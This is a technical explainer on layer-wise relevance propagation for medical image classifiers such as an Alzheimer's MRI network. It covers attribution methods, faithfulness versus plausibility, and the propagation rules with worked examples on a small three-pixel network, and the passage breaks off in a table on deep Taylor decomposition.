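# Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining medical image classifiers

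## What a medical image classifier computes and what a relevance heatmap adds

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It takes the score a trained network computes for one class of image, such as a diagnosis, and divides it among the pixels, giving each pixel a number for its part in the result. Researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap of colours over the image. A group in Berlin published the method in 2015 for image classifiers in general, and medical researchers have since applied it to brain scans and tissue slides.

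In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that receives an MRI scan of a patient's head and returns only an 89% probability that the scan belongs to the Alzheimer's group. A physician cannot base treatment on that figure because it doesn't show whether the network responded to damage in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that Alzheimer's disease affects, or to something with no medical meaning. In this example, an LRP heatmap shows that much of the score came from the hippocampus.

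### From voxels to a class score

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each number is the brightness of one pixel, or of one voxel in a three-dimensional scan. Böhle and colleagues aligned their scans to a reference brain at a resolution of 1 mm, so each voxel is a cube 1 mm wide.

The network itself is a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of units (many papers say neurons). A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The outcome is the unit's activation. Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as that function: it leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For inputs aⱼ, weights wⱼₖ and bias bₖ, the activation of unit k is therefore

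aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ).

With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0.

Each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small neighbourhood of the image, and many units share one set of weights, called a filter. The layer in effect slides the filter across the whole image and computes one activation at each position. The outputs of one filter form a channel, a small image showing where the filter's pattern occurs. The first layer of the Alzheimer's network has eight filters of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, each with 27 weights and a bias. A filter in the second layer spans all eight channels of the first, so it has 216 weights. Two more convolutional layers follow, with 32 and 64 filters.

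Pooling follows each convolutional layer and shrinks the channels. Max pooling keeps only the highest activation in each window, and the windows in this network are two or three voxels wide. If they do not overlap, each position in the last convolutional layer represents a block about 12 mm wide, so the layer summarizes what is present but loses fine detail about its location.

Two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every activation from the layer before, turn that summary into class scores. The final layer has one output unit for "healthy" and one for "Alzheimer's disease", and each unit produces the score, or logit, for its class. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A probability of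 89% corresponds to a gap of about 2.1, whether the scores are 5.0 and 2.9 or 1.0 and −1.1. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred to work with the class score because a probability can rise merely when the scores of the other classes fall.

During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label for each training scan and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Researchers then measure accuracy on test data, which the program did not use in training. Böhle and colleagues had 969 scans from 344 people, up to three per person, and put all of a person's scans in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the network could have gained accuracy on the test data by recognising an individual's anatomy. A good test result doesn't show what the classifier bases its decisions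 on. If a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease, is present in both the training and test data, accuracy stays high even though the classifier is medically worthless.

### Sensitivity and decomposition

People use heatmaps to answer two different questions. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed a little. Decomposition divides the network's actual score among the pixels. For Alzheimer's disease (AD), Böhle and colleagues phrase the first question as "which change in voxels would change the outcome most?" and the second as "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?"

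A linear model shows how far apart the answers can lie. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products. Here is such a model with three pixels and invented numbers:

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Sensitivity (weight squared) | Share of the score (weight × value) |
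|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

The score is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2. Pixel A has the highest sensitivity because brightening it would raise the score faster than changing any other pixel, yet it contributed nothing to the score. All the evidence for the class came from pixel B. Pixel C was evidence against the class, but squaring its weight hides this. The shares add up to the score, while the sensitivities add up to 30, which measures how steeply the score changes around this image rather than how high it is. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes this point about sensitivity analysis in general.

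Simonyan and colleagues start from the same linear model and treat the size of a pixel's weight as its importance, which is correct if the question is how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Samek and colleagues show the result in a photograph of a scooter. Parts of the empty street get high sensitivity because motorbike-like shapes placed there would raise the scooter score, whereas the LRP heatmap marks the scooter. In a medical image, healthy tissue could similarly get high sensitivity because a lesion there would have changed the diagnosis. This is useful for finding out how easily the output could change, but it does not explain the 89%.

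Decomposition has its own problem, which the example does not show. It treats a value of zero as absence. On the T1-weighted scans in the Alzheimer's study, fluid appears dark, and it fills the space left when brain tissue shrinks. A dark voxel can therefore be evidence of shrinkage, but multiplying its weight by a value near zero gives it almost no share. Rescaling the scan so that zero means average brightness instead of black changes the shares, although the anatomy is the same. Any decomposition measures contributions against a reference state, and the choice of reference affects the heatmap.

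### Other attribution methods

An attribution method gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a model's output. Besides LRP, six such methods come up often in medical imaging.

The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel by computing the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel and displaying its magnitude. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), does the same but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces a sharper image.

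Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, these products add up exactly to the class score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often black, to the real image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Both methods are decompositions, and integrated gradients has the advantage of making the reference state explicit.

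Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score over that channel, adds the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. The resulting map has only the resolution of that layer, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. In the Alzheimer's network, it would have one value for each block of about 12 mm. Occlusion needs no gradients. In the version by Zeiler and Fergus that *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes, the experimenter covers one part of the image after another with a grey patch and records the probability of the correct class each time. Occlusion measures the effect of a large change to the image, whereas the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes.

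### Where LRP came from and why medicine took it up

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a way to decompose the score of a non-linear classifier. They argued that a yes-or-no answer is of limited value when the user needs to know where something is or how it is structured. Their method starts at the output and redistributes the class score backwards, layer by layer. The share that each unit or pixel receives is called its relevance, and these shares must sum to the same total in every layer, a requirement called conservation. Positive relevance counts towards the class and negative relevance against it. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and colleagues with earlier work on passing predictions backwards through hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues applied the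 idea to convolutional networks.

The paper lists medical imaging among the uses of image classification, and one of its authors worked at the Charité hospital in Berlin. But the experiments used everyday photographs, geometric shapes and handwritten digits, so they provide no evidence about medical scans.

LRP appealed to medicine largely for practical reasons. It works on a classifier that is already trained, and it doesn't need experts to outline lesions, since one label per image is enough. It also produces a separate map for each patient in the same space as the scan. Earlier programs for detecting Alzheimer's disease relied on measurements chosen by experts, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and a physician could at least read the list of them. A convolutional network learns its own features, so it provides no such list. Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial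 Intelligence*, still name this opacity as the main reason hospitals have been slow to adopt such tools.

Neuroscientists had already applied LRP to EEG recordings and functional MRI when Böhle and colleagues applied it to structural scans. To their knowledge, this was the first use of LRP for classifying a disease from such images. *Relevance analysis of MRI sequences for automatic liver tumor segmentation* (2019) applied the method to abdominal imaging in the same year. Böhle and colleagues cautioned that a heatmap shows where relevance lies and how much there is, but not whether the network responded to shrinkage of the hippocampus or to its shape, or whether a pattern there mattered only in combination with another region.

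### Faithfulness and plausibility

A neurologist who sees strong relevance in the hippocampus will probably find the heatmap convincing, but it may not accurately describe how the network works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) clarifies this distinction for language models, defining plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

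In medical imaging, a heatmap is plausible when it marks what experts expect to see marked. *Evaluating Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a pneumonia heatmap that highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would look for signs of the disease. A radiologist can check this by eye. Faithfulness can't be checked that way because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore change the input, for example by removing the regions the heatmap marks and recording how far the score falls.

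A heatmap can be faithful to the model without being useful for diagnosis, and the reverse is also possible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes a heatmap that marks a lesion even though altering the lesion hardly affects the prediction. It also describes an accurate heatmap that doesn't help with the diagnosis because the model relies on a confounder, a feature that merely accompanies the disease in the data. This second heatmap may be the most useful kind for a developer, since it shows that the model is using a shortcut.

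Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localization and faithfulness on 3,064 MRI slices of brain tumours. They compared an ordinary classifier with one whose training also rewarded consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps when the image was cropped or flipped. The extra training raised the fraction of the heatmap lying inside the tumour outline from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed at 0.57. The study used one data set, one architecture and one random seed, and it tested Grad-CAM rather than LRP, but a single counterexample is enough to show that better overlap does not guarantee a more faithful heatmap. Earlier work had also shown that a program can predict the tumour type in this data set from information outside the tumour. A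 heatmap confined to the tumour would misrepresent a classifier that relied on that information.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited classifiers trained on chest X-rays and medical vision-language models, with separate tests for overlap with the findings and causal effect on the output. The classifiers passed both tests, while every vision-language model failed at least one.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the user takes it for the model's reasoning and acts on it. For example, a physician given a probability of 89% and a heatmap that misleadingly highlights the hippocampus would become more confident without being better informed. Because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, they propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than requiring it to be perfect, for a given model and task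 or even for a single image.

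## Computing relevance from the class score back to the pixels

LRP goes through a trained network twice. The forward pass classifies the image as usual and stores every activation. The backward pass uses those activations and the unchanged weights to redistribute the class score.

### The basic rule

1. The program runs the image through the network and stores the activation aⱼ of every unit. In the input layer, aⱼ is the value of pixel j.
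2. It sets the relevance of the output unit for the chosen class to that unit's score, and the relevance of all other output units to zero.
3. It divides the relevance Rₖ of each unit k among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to k's sum. The contribution of unit j is its activation times the connecting weight, aⱼwⱼₖ.
4. It adds up the shares that each unit j receives from all the units it feeds. The total is the relevance Rⱼ.
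5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 one layer further down until it reaches the pixels.

Bach and colleagues call the share that passes from unit k to unit j a message. Leaving biases aside for now, let zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ be the sum that unit k computes. The message mⱼₖ and the relevance Rⱼ are then

mⱼₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ and Rⱼ = Σₖ mⱼₖ.

This is the basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0. Other propagation rules put a different fraction in front of Rₖ. An inactive ReLU unit contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance to pass on. In max pooling, all the relevance goes to the highest activation in the window.

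Conservation follows in two lines. The messages leaving a unit add up to its relevance, because the fractions add up to 1:

Σⱼ mⱼₖ = Rₖ · (Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) / zₖ = Rₖ.

The total relevance of the lower layer is the sum of all messages between the two layers, and the order of adding makes no difference:

Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ mⱼₖ = Σₖ Σⱼ mⱼₖ = Σₖ Rₖ.

Both layers therefore have the same total relevance. The same is true of every pair of adjacent layers, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score. The second line holds for any fractions, provided that each unit's messages add up to its relevance.

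### A network with three pixels

A small network shows the arithmetic. Its three input pixels have the values 1, 2 and 1. The two hidden units, H1 and H2, are ReLU units without biases. H1 weights the pixels by 1, 1 and −1, and H2 weights them by −1, 1 and 1. The output unit weights H1 by 2 and H2 by −1.

In the forward pass, H1 computes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 and H2 computes −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. The class score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2.

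In the backward pass, the output unit starts with a relevance of 2. H1 contributed 4 to its sum and H2 contributed −2, so H1 receives (4/2) × 2 = 4 and H2 receives (−2/2) × 2 = −2. H1 has more relevance than the entire score because H2 counts against the class. The same division then takes relevance down to the pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to H1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
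| Message from H1 (relevance 4) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Contribution to H2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Message from H2 (relevance −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Pixel relevance | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

Pixel 1 receives positive relevance from H2 because it lowered that unit's activation, and H2 counts against the class. Pixel 2 contributed most to both hidden units but ends with a relevance of only 2, because its two messages, 4 and −2, partly cancel. A heatmap shows only their sum.

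In this network, a pixel's relevance equals the change in the score when that pixel alone is set to zero. Without pixel 1, the score falls from 2 to −1, a drop of 3. Without pixel 3, it rises by 3. This does not hold for groups of pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 have a combined relevance of 5, but setting both to zero lowers the score by only 3, because H1's sum becomes −1 and the ReLU raises it to zero. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that none of the methods they compare, including LRP, can match the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly.

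### Why gradient times input gives the same numbers

If pixel 1 rises by a small amount, H1 rises by that amount and H2 falls by it, so the score rises three times as much and the derivative for pixel 1 is 3. For pixel 2 it is 2 − 1 = 1, and for pixel 3 it is −2 − 1 = −3. Multiplying these derivatives by the pixel values 1, 2 and 1 gives 3, 2 and −3, which match the relevances in the table.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that this holds for the basic rule in any ReLU network. The proof goes down layer by layer. Suppose that the relevance of every unit k in some layer is its activation times gₖ, the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is the score itself and whose derivative is 1. The basic rule then gives each unit in the layer below

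Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖgₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ,

where the last sum runs over the active units only. An active ReLU unit passes its sum on unchanged, so aₖ and zₖ cancel, while an inactive unit drops out. By the chain rule, what remains after aⱼ is the derivative of the class score with respect to aⱼ. The assumption therefore holds in the lower layer too, and so on down to the pixels.

The identity does not hold for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues show that the basic rule always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its sum, f(z)/z, replaces the derivative of the activation function. Both are 1 for an active ReLU unit, but they differ for a sigmoid, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. A developer can therefore compute LRP with the automatic differentiation built into any deep-learning library by swapping in that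 ratio. This takes a single backward pass, whereas methods that alter the image piece by piece can need hours for one image.

The basic rule also shares the weaknesses of gradient times input. In very deep networks the gradient varies erratically, and *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes explanations based on it as systematically noisy. The paper says LRP avoids this problem, but that can only be true of other propagation rules, because applying the basic rule throughout a ReLU network gives exactly gradient times input.

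The basic rule also misses the effect of inputs that switch a unit off. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0. When both inputs are −1, its only hidden unit becomes inactive and the output falls to 0.1. The inputs caused the drop, but their gradients and relevance are both zero. A classifier for Alzheimer's disease could contain a unit that responds to intact tissue and lowers the disease score. If shrinkage switched that unit off, the basic rule would assign no relevance to the shrinkage through it.

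Deep Taylor decomposition derives propagation rules by approximating each unit's relevance linearly around a reference point. This more elaborate derivation was meant to be more stable than the gradient, but it does not necessarily improve on it. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that if the reference points stay fixed while a layer's input changes slightly, the result is again the gradient, multiplied by the difference between the input and its reference.

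### Biases and near-zero denominators

Most trained networks have biases, which contribute to a unit's sum but don't come from any pixel. If zₖ includes the bias bₖ, the fractions for the real inputs no longer add up to 1. The messages leaving unit k then add up to Rₖ(1 − bₖ/zₖ), and the remaining Rₖbₖ/zₖ goes to the bias.

Suppose H1 has a bias of 2. Its activation becomes 4, the class score becomes 6 and H1's relevance becomes 8. Half of H1's sum came from the bias, so only 4 of the 8 reach the pixels. The pixel relevances are still 3, 2 and −3, which add up to 2 instead of the score of 6. With a negative bias, the pixel relevances add up to more than the score. If the bias is −0.5, the score is 1 and H1 has a relevance of 3, but it passes on 4, and the pixel relevances again add up to 2.

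Bach and colleagues mention that one can hand the bias's share back to the inputs, for example in equal parts. One can also leave the bias out of the denominator, which restores conservation by scaling up every message. For the network with a bias of 2, the three treatments give:

| Treatment of the bias | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
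| The pixels split its share equally | 4.33 | 3.33 | −1.67 | 6 |
| The denominator omits the bias | 5 | 6 | −5 | 6 |

Only the top row agrees with gradient times input. The other rows add up to the class score, but only because they assign to this image's pixels a constant that the network adds for every image. Current software often keeps the bias in the denominator, as in the general formula in Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*. R Documentation's *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)* warns that the decomposition is generally approximate for this reason. A gap between the pixel total and the class score therefore does not prove that there is a programming error.

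Small denominators cause a different problem, because the fractions grow without limit as a unit's sum approaches zero. If the unit's inputs contribute 4 and −3.99, its sum is 0.01 and the fractions are 400 and −399. At exactly zero, the rule is undefined. In a ReLU network, if propagation starts from the class score and biases are kept in the denominator, the damage is limited because the unit's relevance shrinks along with its sum. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that one can avoid the division by computing gradient times input directly.

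Dividing by a unit's sum causes problems when the sum is small but the unit's relevance is not. A sigmoid unit with a sum of 0.01 has an output of about 0.5, so the ratio of output to sum is about 50. Ancona and colleagues compared four convolutional networks for handwritten digits that differed in their activation function. With sigmoid and with softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose output at zero is about 0.7, LRP failed to give meaningful results and concentrated the relevance on a few pixels. They suspect that this ratio is the cause but did not isolate it. A ReLU network can have the same problem if the denominator omits the bias. For example, a unit's activation of 2 may come entirely from its bias while the contributions of its inputs almost cancel. The usual remedy is to add a small constant that moves the denominator away from zero, but this absorbs some relevance.

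### Choosing the starting value

The class score is the usual starting value, but some programs use another. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) sets the chosen class to 1 and all others to 0. Every message is proportional to the relevance above it, so starting the three-pixel network at 1 instead of 2 halves the pixel relevances to 1.5, 1 and −1.5. The pattern stays the same, but the maps of two patients no longer show whose score was higher. The highest class score can also be negative, and under the basic rule a starting value of 1 then reverses the sign of every pixel's relevance.

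Setting the output unit's relevance to the probability instead of the score also only rescales the map. Bach and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.5 from the probability, so that zero means complete uncertainty and 89% becomes 0.39.

Treating the softmax as one more layer and explaining its output has a larger effect. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the score of its own class is p(1 − p). This is about 0.1 at 89% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so gradient times input computed on the probability shrinks as the network becomes more certain. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example for their method, DeepLIFT, which measures contributions against a reference input. A sigmoid receives the sum of two inputs. If one input is 100 and the other 0, the input of 100 gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although neither has become weaker evidence.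 The input's contribution to the sum before the sigmoid is 100 in both cases, so they recommend starting from that sum.

The class score also has a drawback, because it ignores the competing classes. Shrikumar and colleagues note that an input that raises all scores equally doesn't change the probabilities. Such an input still receives relevance for each class. We can see how much this can matter by calling the three-pixel network's existing output class A and adding a class B with a weight of 2 for H1 and −1.5 for H2. Class B has a score of 1, and the probability of class A is 73%.

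| Starting value | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of class A | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Score of class B | 3.5 | 1 | −3.5 | 1 |
| Score of A minus score of B | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Pixel 1 has the highest relevance for class A, but it raises the score of class B even more, so it counts against A in the comparison. Pixel 3 has negative relevance for A but counts in favor of A in the comparison. Under the basic rule, subtracting the two maps gives the same result as propagating the difference from a single output unit with the weights 0 and 0.5.

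Both maps are valid, but they explain different quantities. For the Alzheimer's network, the map of the disease score shows what raised or lowered that score, and the map of the difference shows what favoured "Alzheimer's disease" over "healthy". The map of the difference better explains a reported probability of 89%, because that probability depends only on the difference between the scores. With more than two classes, the analyst has to choose what to compare the target class with. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the average of the output weights over all classes. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) argues that looking only at the target class can assign relevance to the wrong regions. It starts from the gradient of the softmax, in which the other classes have a negative sign.

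### Conservation does not single out one answer

Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that messages conserve relevance, not by one formula, and they show with a counterexample how little that requirement guarantees. Take a linear classifier whose score f is the sum of a bias and one contribution c from each input. Give each input the relevance

R = f · |c| / Σ|c|,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all inputs. The relevances add up to f, so the method conserves relevance perfectly. But they all have the same sign as f. For a patient with a positive disease score, every pixel would count as evidence of disease, including those that lowered the score.

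The same formula works layer by layer in the three-pixel network without biases. The contributions of 4 and −2 to the output give H1 a relevance of 1.33 and H2 a relevance of 0.67. The pixels then receive 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The relevances in each layer add up to 2, as they should. Because all the hidden weights have the same size, each pixel's relevance is half its brightness. The heatmap would therefore look tidy, but it would only copy the image and not show how the network weighted the pixels.

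Ruling out such a map requires further conditions. Bach and colleagues consider requiring that, among inputs that contribute positively to a unit with positive relevance, a larger contribution never receive a smaller message. The counterexample satisfies this condition because it reverses only inputs with negative contributions, but it violates their requirement that negative relevance mark evidence against the class. Samek, Arras and colleagues also list a meaningful sign as a requirement separate from conservation, and add that relevance must depend on both the feature's presence in the image and the model's use of it.

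Two rules can meet these demands and still rank the pixels differently. In the network with a bias of 2, splitting the bias's share equally and omitting the bias from the denominator both conserve the score of 6 and agree on the sign of every pixel, but one map ranks pixel 1 highest and the other ranks pixel 2 highest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include the conservation rule among the assumptions that a study should report with its heatmap, because every attribution method relies on assumptions.

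## Choosing a propagation rule for each layer

Under the basic rule, a unit whose inputs contribute 4 and −3.99 gives both of them enormous shares of its relevance, because the rule divides each contribution by their sum, 0.01. Most other rules address this problem. Some enlarge the denominator to shrink the shares, and others weight positive and negative contributions differently. An analyst can also use different rules in different layers, with one near the output and another near the pixels.

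### Rules for the hidden layers

The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

Each unit then passes on only the fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of its relevance, and the rest disappears. With ε = 0.25, the unit above has fractions of 15.4 and −15.3 instead of 400 and −399, and it passes on about 4% of its relevance. A unit with a sum of 10 passes on 98%. The rule keeps the signs of the basic rule and removes relevance mainly where positive and negative contributions cancel, so the map becomes sparser and less noisy. Image classifiers usually use it in the layers near the output. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that a small ε also worked well for convolutional networks that classify text.

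The gamma rule strengthens positive weights. Writing w⁺ for a weight with negative values replaced by zero,

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ.

The γ rule reduces to the basic rule when γ = 0. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less, the denominator of an active unit moves away from zero, and the map becomes smoother. Some negative relevance remains at any finite γ. The rule suits the middle layers, where activations cannot be negative. It is risky at an output unit with a negative score, because multiplying the positive contributions by 1 + γ can bring the denominator to zero. For example, contributions of 1 and −3 cancel at γ = 2.

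The alpha-beta rule separates the two kinds of contribution and divides each by its own total:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻) · Rₖ, with α = 1 + β.

The superscript minus keeps only negative values. Contributions don't cancel in either denominator, and β controls how much negative relevance appears. The condition on α ensures conservation only for units that receive contributions of both signs. If all the inputs contribute positively, the messages add up to α times the unit's relevance unless the program handles that case separately.

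When a unit receives both positive and negative contributions, the absolute values of the messages it passes back add up to α + β times its relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the sum of absolute relevance can therefore triple at each layer before messages of opposite sign cancel. Montavon and colleagues report that these values worked well on CaffeNet, an early network for photographs, but that α = 1 and β = 0 gave more stable results on the deeper GoogLeNet. The growth at each layer may explain this difference.

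The setting α = 1 and β = 0 has its own name, the z-plus rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ · Rₖ.

The α1β0 rule is a common choice for convolutional layers. If the class score is positive, the rule produces no negative relevance anywhere in the network. The maps are smooth, and relevance spreads over every input that excited a relevant unit. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that using this rule in every layer is equivalent to another method, Excitation Backprop, so a study that reports agreement between the two has compared a method with itself.

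Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared propagation rules on VGG-16, a convolutional network for photographs. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's relevance map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

The three-pixel network from the previous section shows how the rules affect an explanation. Its pixels have the values 1, 2 and 1, and its class score is 2. Each row below applies one rule to both layers.

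| Rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 | −1.33 | 0.89 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4.67 | 2.67 | −5.33 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 2 |

Only hidden unit H1 contributes positively to the score, so under the z-plus rule it receives all 2 units of relevance and H2 receives none. Pixels 1 and 2 contribute 1 and 2 to H1, so they split its relevance in a 1:2 ratio.

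Pixel 1 is the most relevant under the basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules, and pixel 2 is the most relevant under gamma and z-plus. Pixel 3 has the largest entry of all in magnitude under alpha-beta but zero relevance under z-plus, although setting it to zero would raise the score from 2 to 5. A reader who saw only the z-plus map would conclude that nothing in the image counted against the class. Epsilon only rescales the basic map here because both hidden units have the same sum. In a real network the sums differ, so epsilon also changes the pattern.

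### Rules for the pixel layer

The gamma and z-plus rules are designed for inputs that are never negative. ReLU activations meet this condition, but pixels often don't, because many programs shift an image so that its average brightness is zero. There are therefore three special rules for the lowest layer, which takes the pixels as input.

The flat rule divides each unit's relevance equally among the n inputs it covers, so every input receives Rₖ/n from unit k. The w-squared rule divides it by the squares of the weights:

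Rⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ² · Rₖ.

The flat rule ignores the values of individual pixels or voxels. It preserves the sign of the relevance from the layer above and blurs the map over the width of a filter. In the Alzheimer's network described earlier, the first filters are 3 mm wide, so the blur is small compared with the size of the hippocampus. The rule is useful when the analyst wants to know which regions the network used as evidence and does not want the brightness of single voxels to affect the map.

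The bounded-input rule, which papers write as zᴮ, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − hⱼwⱼₖ⁻) / Σᵢ(xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − hᵢwᵢₖ⁻) · Rₖ.

The numerator is the pixel's contribution minus the lowest contribution that any permitted value could have made. It can't be negative, so this rule also preserves the sign of the relevance from the layer above. Dark pixels, such as those showing fluid on a T1-weighted scan, can also receive relevance. A black pixel with a negative weight receives a share because a brighter one would have reduced the unit's activation.

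Suppose the basic rule has assigned 4 to H1 and −2 to H2 in the three-pixel network, and that pixels range from 0 to 2. The flat and w-squared rules give every pixel 0.67, because all the weights have the same size. The bounded rule gives the three pixels 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Pixel 3 changes from −3 to 0.5 because the bounded rule compares its value of 1 with 2, the pixel value that would have suppressed H1 most.

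*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the w-squared and bounded rules and compared them on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with 400 hidden units learned to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Both rules produced blurred maps, but the bounded rule's maps covered the whole digit and lined up well with the strokes, while the w-squared maps were slightly misaligned. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the border of the image, which contained no information. Because the network had only one hidden layer and the maps were judged by eye, the comparison is weak evidence about deep classifiers.

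### Deep Taylor decomposition

These two rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory meant to replace the heuristics that Bach and colleagues had largely relied on to choose their original rules. It derives rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slope there.

1. Choose a root point, an input at which the function is zero. Ideally it resembles the actual image but lacks the object that the network detected.
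2. Expand the function around the root point. The value at the actual image is then approximately the sum, over all pixels, of the slope at the root point times the difference between the pixel's actual value and its value at the root point. Each term is that pixel's relevance.
3. Do this for one unit at a time. For a whole network, finding the nearest root point is a slow search that may fail. For a single ReLU unit, the function is a weighted sum cut off at zero, and its root points are simply the inputs that bring the sum to zero.
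4. Move from the actual input x in some direction v until the unit's sum reaches zero. The slope is the weight vector, so input j receives the share wⱼₖvⱼ / Σᵢwᵢₖvᵢ of the unit's relevance.
5. Repeat this in the layer below. In a deep network, the relevance of a unit also depends on everything above it, so the theory assumes that relevance equals the unit's activation times a positive constant. The constant cancels from the fraction in step 4, and the same rules apply.

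Each direction produces a different rule. Take H1 alone, with weights 1, 1 and −1, pixel values 1, 2 and 1, and a relevance equal to its activation of 2:

| Rule | Root point | Relevance of the three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −1 |
| W-squared | 0.33, 1.33, 1.67 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
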